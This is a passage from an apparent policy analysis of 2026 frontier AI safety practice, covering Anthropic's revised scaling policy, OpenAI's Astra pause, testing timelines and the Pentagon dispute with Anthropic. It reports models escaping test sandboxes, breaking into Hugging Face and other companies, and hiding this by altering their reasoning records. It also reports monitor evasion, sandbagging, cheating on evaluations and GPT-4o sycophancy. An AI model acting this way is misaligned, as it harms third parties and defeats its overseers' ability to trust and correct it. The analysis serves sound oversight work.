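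Testing whether safety's share has fallen would require each company to publish these totals for several years, ideally starting before 2023, with staff numbers sorted into the same categories. Records of how much compute safety and product teams each requested and received would also help, and would have resolved most of the dispute over Superalignment.

Those records would still not show whether the resources were enough. To find out, safety staff would have to list, before each major model, the experiments and tests they considered necessary, and afterwards the ones they had dropped for lack of people or chips. Researchers can always think of another experiment, so an outside evaluator would need to judge whether the list was reasonable. If the dropped items grew more numerous and more important from one model to the next, safety would be falling behind even if the company's safety budget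 was rising. The lists would also help people who propose reserving a fixed share of compute for safety, who now have to pick a percentage without knowing what the work requires.

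## Do written safety promises hold when keeping them is costly?

OpenAI's promise of compute for Superalignment was too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company kept it. Safety frameworks are more specific because they link a named danger to a required response. They matter most when that response would stop a company from training or selling its next model. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced that possibility in 2026. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep it. OpenAI paused some training, but released the model involved less than a month after first warning about it.

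### Anthropic's original promise

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in September 2023. It grouped the safeguards for its capability thresholds into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the one before. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

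The policy also contained a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards were not ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, cites an earlier description of the policy in which Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

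In 2023, a footnote in Anthropic's policy made an exception for competitors' conduct, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help to stop it. Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, broadened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate. This meant that an ordinary competitor with somewhat weaker safeguards could release Anthropic from its promise 16 months before version 3.0.

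Anthropic also adjusted some smaller promises. In October 2024 it disclosed in the policy's public version log that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the added risk to be minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the change minor, but it made the standard easier to meet in the same month that the company began using ASL-3 safeguards.

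The ASL-3 safeguards are also the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. To comply, the company developed increasingly accurate filters that check both requests and answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. It found it could do this alone and at reasonable cost. The promises it later changed would have been much more expensive to keep.

### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

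Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The table follows Williams and Freund's comparison with the previous version.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | No pause commitment |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | Anthropic will keep at least ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do |
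| Theft of model weights by states | A future ASL-4 security standard | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Models that automate AI research | A written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, due once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Work toward relevant safety goals, due once AI doubles the pace of progress |
| Future safeguards | Requirements for two levels beyond current abilities | Requirements for the next level only |
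| Safety goals | No public list | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Overall risk | No regular published assessment | A Risk Report every three to six months |

The recommendations describe what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic promises to "strive to advance" them, but it does not promise to follow them if other developers don't. Its unilateral commitments are more modest and mostly preserve existing protections. Williams and Freund emphasise that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard then in use, so the change affects more capable models it had not yet built.

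Version 3.0 also reversed the starting point for those future safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could relax them if competitors did less. Now it begins with weaker ones and will adopt stricter ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Suppose two equally advanced companies would each accept strict safeguards as long as the other did. If both followed the old rule, they would start out strict and have no reason to relax, but under the new rule they would start with weaker safeguards and neither would move first. In the middle case of Fudenberg and Koh's race model, where either racing or restraint can last, the choice of starting rule could help determine which one the companies settle into.

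By contrast, another new commitment could let a competitor raise Anthropic's standards by going first. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost to its own.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all of its public models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. In them, the company explains why it decided to go ahead with a model and assesses both the overall risk and the marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds beyond what competitors' models already create. If a decision rests partly on marginal risk, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Under these rules, Anthropic can publish the view that the industry is creating unacceptable danger and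 still release its own model.

Version 3.0 removed cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without making them a formal risk category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think a cyber catastrophe was unlikely. Six months later, OpenAI restricted work on a model because of its cyber abilities.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. In version 3.1, it clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, without promising to do so. It also reported meeting two Roadmap goals within six weeks, although one was only to launch a set of ambitious security projects. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical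 and biological weapons, and version 3.4 took effect in July.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic mainly argues that no company can keep the overall risk low by itself. It says that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic is applying the argument for staying near the front of the race to a promise that could have taken it out of the race.

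Anthropic also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish. In uncertain cases the company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its uncertainty about the risk weakened the case for action.

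The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would require very costly safeguards or even a pause. This incentive made the thresholds much less useful as a public warning.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed that threshold and kept only the higher one. The timing is consistent with Anthropic moving a limit as its models approached it, but also with the company's explanation that the limit had become too unclear to use. Anthropic had also promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by any model well beyond Opus 4.5, even if the model did not cross the threshold,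 and it did publish one for Opus 4.6.

The perverse incentive is a good reason not to let a company decide when its own costly rule applies, but a weaker reason to drop the rule, since an outside body could decide instead. Anthropic answers that no well-established organisations yet exist for broad external review. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them, for instance by committing to work with them, which would show potential reviewers that there is demand.

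Anthropic also said it might be unable to keep some promises however much it spent. A report by RAND, a research organisation, describes its highest security standard, level 5, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. That supports no longer requiring a single company to meet level 5. But Anthropic also moved level 4, which would protect model weights from theft by states, to its recommendations for the industry. The case for that change depends more on the argument about cost and competition.

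### Whether the old promise was binding

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defended it in a post that Williams and Freund discuss. He acknowledged that the version's biggest change was moving away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. He also described how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and wrote that sufficient regulation looked unlikely.

Many people had understood the old commitment as firm. Some later complained that Anthropic had made it seem more binding than it was, while others argued that it had been stronger than the company now suggested. Williams and Freund think the exception for competitors had always made the promise conditional, but they criticise Anthropic for not correcting the impression that it was binding. Anthropic's public descriptions gave readers good reason to expect a pause, even though the footnote allowed the company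 to avoid one.

Their own first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", but they became more favourable as they studied it. They reasoned that Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and fall behind when it had to pause. It could keep the promise and then use the exception, which would tempt it to claim that its model added little risk even if it added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last choice because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

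They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government action, while a pause would have been a convincing sign of danger. Anthropic will attract less attention if it reports a high risk and then justifies the release. The new system also depends heavily on what Anthropic says about itself. The company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the published reports, and it needs an independent review only in narrow circumstances.

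Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. Such promises would cost far less than a pause, and outsiders could check them more easily if the company published the figures. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation, and that Anthropic's efforts seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning called for.

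Anthropic did eventually slow down, after it had withdrawn its promise to do so. In August 2026 it argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Amodei nevertheless announced the pretraining delay that November. A voluntary delay reduces risk as much as a required one of the same length, but competitors and the public can't count on another.

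### OpenAI's exception for competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first published in 2023, sets two main thresholds for a model's abilities. A "High" ability could greatly increase an existing danger, so OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases the model. A "Critical" ability could create a new kind of danger with no close precedent, so OpenAI also needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never intends to sell the model. For three abilities, including cyberattacks, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

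OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. Under the conditions it set, the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

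These conditions require more than matching a careless competitor, but the minimum still depends on that competitor's safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts at misuse and a competitor's stopped 40%, OpenAI could meet the last condition by stopping 45%. The condition on overall risk is supposed to prevent such a large drop, but how well it does so depends on how OpenAI measures existing danger. If criminals can easily use the competitor's model, OpenAI could argue that weakening its own safeguards would add little danger. Several companies could make that argument in turn, even if their models together gave criminals more options and made failures more likely.

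Competitors' models can also influence ordinary release decisions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not attach the same three conditions to that judgement. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

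*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review of the 2025 version, praised the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. The reviewer objected that OpenAI generally did not specify how certain it had to be that a safeguard worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta were also among the companies retreating from their pause pledges, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors do. Williams and Freund had worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse. Some may have, but OpenAI wrote its exception ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0, so Anthropic's change can't explain all of the retreat.

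### What OpenAI paused in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the restricted environment where the company was testing them and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's tests of Astra, an unreleased model that had not taken part in the break-in, showed a large increase in cyber abilities. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

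A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, and an official there called the disclosure voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

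People often refer to OpenAI's restrictions as a single pause, but there were several, with different causes and lengths.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each project |
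| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After the incident, for two weeks | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| Work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | 7 August | Each project could resume once it met the requirements, but many were still waiting on 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |

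On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. A limited set of organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to get it over the following days (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*).

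The large run that restarted on 28 August was meant for future versions of Astra, so the hold on it delayed OpenAI's later models more than the one it released in September.

### What changed before the release

OpenAI made it harder for a model to get from its research systems to the internet or to other internal networks. It encrypted saved copies of Astra and tightened access to them. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it as a coding agent. When OpenAI released Astra, it added monitoring for customers similar to what it already used internally. That monitoring is a continuing expense, in addition to the delay.

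Astra itself also did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's tests. It refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without the protections OpenAI uses in its products, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

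OpenAI released Astra knowing that monitoring, one of its three main safeguards, would work less well if the model tried to defeat it. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes hid acts of sabotage. OpenAI noted that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke fewer security rules than Sol overall.

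According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report, and OpenAI's leadership accepted that the safeguards were adequate for a public launch. The company published a summary of the report but withheld details that might help attackers. Outside organisations tested parts of the system, but OpenAI judged whether it had met its own standard.

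### Promise, short delay or response to an incident

The restrictions of 7 August are the strongest evidence that OpenAI kept a promise. Its framework required safeguards while a Critical model was being developed, and OpenAI stopped Astra work that lacked them before it was certain that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had some grounds to argue that Astra fell short. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the company's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts found more alarming results. With access to the source code, Astra built a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours and adapted it to the official release in another 12.

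OpenAI declared the threshold crossed, a step that Anthropic feared its own policy discouraged. But the declaration was much less disruptive than the long halt Anthropic had in mind, because OpenAI concluded within weeks that its new safeguards were sufficient. A developer would have a much stronger incentive to avoid such a declaration if it didn't expect to have adequate safeguards soon.

Whether OpenAI followed the framework exactly depends on the meaning of "halt further development". Some Astra training and testing continued throughout August because it met the new security requirements. OpenAI could reasonably argue that those requirements were the safeguards the framework called for. On a stricter reading, OpenAI had to stop all development until it had published a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical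 level. On 18 August 2026, 11 days after finding that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI still described the update as future work. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described another unfinished framework, which would codify the safety documentation that OpenAI thought companies should require before continuing a frontier training run.

It is harder to judge how much the delay hurt OpenAI. The company wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no amounts and had announced no release date to compare with the actual one. Astra came out 27 days after the warning of 7 August, so the Critical finding delayed it by less than four weeks, even if OpenAI could otherwise have released it on the day of the warning. Some of that time would probably have gone to testing anyway. The earlier two-week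 training pause may have added to the delay, and the hold on the large run slowed later models by an unknown amount. With rivals so close, losing a few weeks is a real sacrifice, but it would not put a company out of contention. Axios similarly observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions but that "neither is stopping".

The two-week training pause seems mainly to have been a response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it paused the training after the incident to strengthen its isolation, monitoring and alignment work. However, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) and described them to Axios as part of a broader tightening of standards (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The two accounts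 are compatible if the incident prompted the pause and the findings about Astra led to further restrictions. Even without a safety framework, OpenAI would have had strong reasons to repair its research systems, because its own models had just broken out of them and into another company's systems.

The framework therefore seems to have influenced how OpenAI handled Astra, but the incident explains much of the pause that attracted attention, so the episode is weak evidence of how the company would act if only tests indicated a danger and the public didn't know about it. The exception for competitors also remains untested. OpenAI did not invoke it in *Path to Astra* or its safety overview, and was not responding to a competitor's release of a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

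## Is safety testing cut short before release?

OpenAI released Astra once its leaders, relying heavily on tests, judged the safeguards adequate. Outside testers at several companies have had a week or less with a new model. But OpenAI blamed the best-documented failure on missing tests and a bad decision, and did not mention a lack of time.

### From a trained model to a launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps a ChatGPT update went through at the time. Engineers tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one candidate model. Automated tests measured its skill at tasks such as maths and coding, and experts talked to it in what staff called "vibe checks". Safety tests mainly checked whether it would help a malicious user, and a failure could block the launch. If the model might be at the frontier, staff also tested it for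 dangerous abilities, and people inside and outside the company attacked it to find weaknesses. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small number of users to see how they responded.

Some tests could not stop a launch. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress.

The decision to delay a release is mainly up to the company's leaders. Outside testers can decline to give a verdict, but the company may release the model anyway. In 2026 the US government also began to influence launch dates. Tech Brew cited a report that OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 in phases because officials wanted to vet it first.

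A launch date puts the most pressure on safety testing when testers find a flaw late. Suppose a company finishes a candidate model 14 days before launch and its tests take ten days. If testers find a serious flaw on the tenth day and the repair takes five more, the repaired model is ready a day after the planned launch. Repeating all the tests would make the launch 11 days late. The company could instead repeat only the tests that seem relevant to the repair, which is quicker but could miss a new problem the repair caused.

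### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The problem began in training, where OpenAI combined several reward signals to score the model's answers. It had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. In an early assessment, the company said that this signal and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

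A made-up example shows how that can happen. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.74. If that share rises to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.70.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI judged A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that had learned to flatter users for approval would tend to do well on such a test, so the result was poor evidence that the training had worked as intended.

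Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy. It therefore had to weigh good quantitative results against the testers' vague unease. It released the model on the basis of those results, and later called this "the wrong call".

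OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

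OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

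Outsiders can't easily check the first promise, because they never see an update that OpenAI decides to hold back.

The case is a mild example of executives overruling a warning. The warning was vague, OpenAI's account mentions no deadline or rival, and the company could undo the mistake within days because the model ran on its own servers. Still, user approval outweighed the experts' judgement, and it is close to what a company selling subscriptions wants to increase. A rollback would also be little help if a model had already shown somebody how to make a weapon.

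### How long outside testers get

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester said the company should become more cautious as its models improved. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

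Published documents allow a partial check. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used a Claude model to collect the testing periods that companies and testers disclosed, then spot-checked and corrected the results. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (original version) | May 2024 | Several red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch, inferred from dates |
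| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |

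These testing periods support the report that testers often got only days, and they show that Anthropic's outside testers had no more time than OpenAI's. They don't show a steady decline in testing time, since METR had three times as long with GPT-5 as with GPT-4.5. The list also omits companies' own tests and every model whose testing period is secret.

The often repeated claim that testing time fell by 40–60% is unsupported. It also doesn't match the *Financial Times* report of a cut from six months to one week, which would be about 96%.

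Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Among the models in the table that were released since September 2024, only GPT-5 came close. METR received it four weeks before launch and spent three weeks evaluating it.

The clearest sign that time limited the findings comes from Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a first version 12 days before the launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop. Anthropic disclosed this in its safety report and released the model.

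Testers also need the right version of a model. The UK institute could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that limited access, information or time can weaken an evaluation.

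Testers can have good access and still not get a clear answer. METR (2026) had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and could read its raw reasoning, but Sol cheated so often that METR could not measure its abilities reliably. METR estimates the length of the software tasks, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Another week of testing on the same tasks would probably not have shown which figure was more accurate.

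### Late and missing safety reports

When developers release a model, they usually publish a report of its safety tests, called a system card or model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card three weeks later, on 16 April. The company said it had already tested the model for safety, but planned to publish the card when the model became generally available because it considered the March release experimental. People were already using the model by then, and the experimental label did not reduce the risk to them.

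xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report and published a model card on 20 August. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said in the meantime that xAI had tested the model for dangerous abilities. A late report therefore doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests. It does mean that for three weeks in Google's case and six in xAI's, the public had only the company's word for what the tests had found.

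In 2026, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but not for the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro. It had earlier explained a similar gap for GPT-5 by saying that the Pro version was the same model using more computation per answer, so the existing results were strong proxies. This argument is reasonable for behaviors such as refusing a request, but weaker for dangerous abilities, which extra computation may increase.

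OpenAI published Astra's system card on launch day. Over the next three weeks, it corrected health-test scores that a misconfiguration had distorted and explained more fully why finding no failures in its alignment tests did not prove the model reliable. A report published promptly can still contain errors, but outsiders can't check for them until they have the report.

### Models in use before any launch

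A company can use a new model internally for months without setting a release date, so nothing forces it to finish the usual tests first. At a briefing on 29 September 2026, Alan Chan of GovAI said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He added that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" and that this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, but he named none (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He also doubted that the tests companies publish reflect how they use their models.

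When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, they tried to hide what they had done by altering the records of their own reasoning, according to Chan's colleague Sam Manning. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Gioino writes that the company's monitoring also failed to flag what the models were doing. Anthropic's models broke into three companies' systems during tests that Anthropic also ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

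Testers have a good reason to remove safeguards. If a filter blocks every attack, they can't learn what the model could do without it. But removing the filter is dangerous if they don't also strengthen the surrounding barriers. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one barrier, the configuration of the test environment. An outside organisation had mistakenly left its environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards.

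These break-ins happened during tests, so they are weaker evidence about how employees use models in ordinary work. But Anthropic's response gives some support to Chan's wider point. The company extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of AI agents only after the incidents, and was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

OpenAI responded by treating internal use more like a launch. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it as a coding agent, and the company restricted its use for an initial period before making it more widely available.

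Chan and Manning's comments went beyond the paper they had just published with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) mainly discuss a future in which AI speeds up its own development, and they don't survey the safeguards each company uses. They argue that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing, because they use the relevant models internally first and current reporting rules cover such use poorly. They suggest that governments consider requiring independent tests before internal deployment, or placing outside auditors inside some companies. Governments could also require companies to report how they decide to widen a model's internal use, and any incidents that follow.

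Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would restrict companies to publicly released models for their own research. That would end the gap between internal and public models, but it could push a company to release a dangerous model early so that its researchers could use it.

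### Whether automated tests make up for lost time

OpenAI's defence of shorter testing is plausible for some kinds of test. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran it on more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on its staff's coding work, and flagged about half as many cases of serious misbehaviour as for Sol. Human testers could not have reviewed that many tasks in a few weeks. Automated tools can also retry every known attack on each new version, so retesting after a fix no longer takes weeks of manual work.

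Automation helps less with problems that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's automated tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, while people who talked to the model sensed that something was wrong. Automated reviewers also make mistakes. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

Anthropic's experience suggests that automating work can shift delays to the people who check the results. By spring 2026 the company was creating training environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on, faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct ones. In April Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. The freeze is evidence that a company will sometimes stop for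 quality control, although Anthropic had let the backlog build up first.

To show whether shorter testing is good enough, a company would have to publish its testing dates, any tests it dropped, and when testers found each serious flaw. If testers found 12 flaws in the first week and none in the second, a third week would probably add little, but if they found six in each week, the company stopped too early. Flaws that emerged after release would show what both human testers and automated tests had missed.

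A direct experiment would be better still. A developer could give one outside team a week with a model and automated tools, give an equally skilled team four weeks with the same model and tools, and compare what they found. Repeating this with several models would show how much the extra three weeks help, and for which kinds of danger.

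## Do governments push AI research toward use and away from safety?

Governments buy AI systems, run public research institutes, and set priorities through speeches and joint statements. They don't always push in the same direction. In 2026, US officials wanted to vet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its full release, while the Pentagon spent much of that year removing Anthropic's models from its classified systems because the company would not drop two limits on their use.

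### The terms the Pentagon wanted

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail how the relationship broke down.

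The terms for military use of Claude were already looser than the commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human deciding that it should. These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do or block it by technical means.

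In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a memo in which he ordered similar wording for all the department's AI contracts and promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its prohibitions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The objection to autonomous weapons was a safety judgement that drew on the company's own testing. A government can more easily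 argue that a supplier should not decide questions about surveillance, because that objection was partly a view about what the law should allow.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Claude as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

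### The ban and the supply-chain label

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of sensitive systems. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), officials usually apply it to foreign companies. Hegseth went beyond the designation by also declaring that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

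The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting Anthropic off within days. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. The designation relied on a four-page memo that described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the memo. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

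### What rival companies accepted

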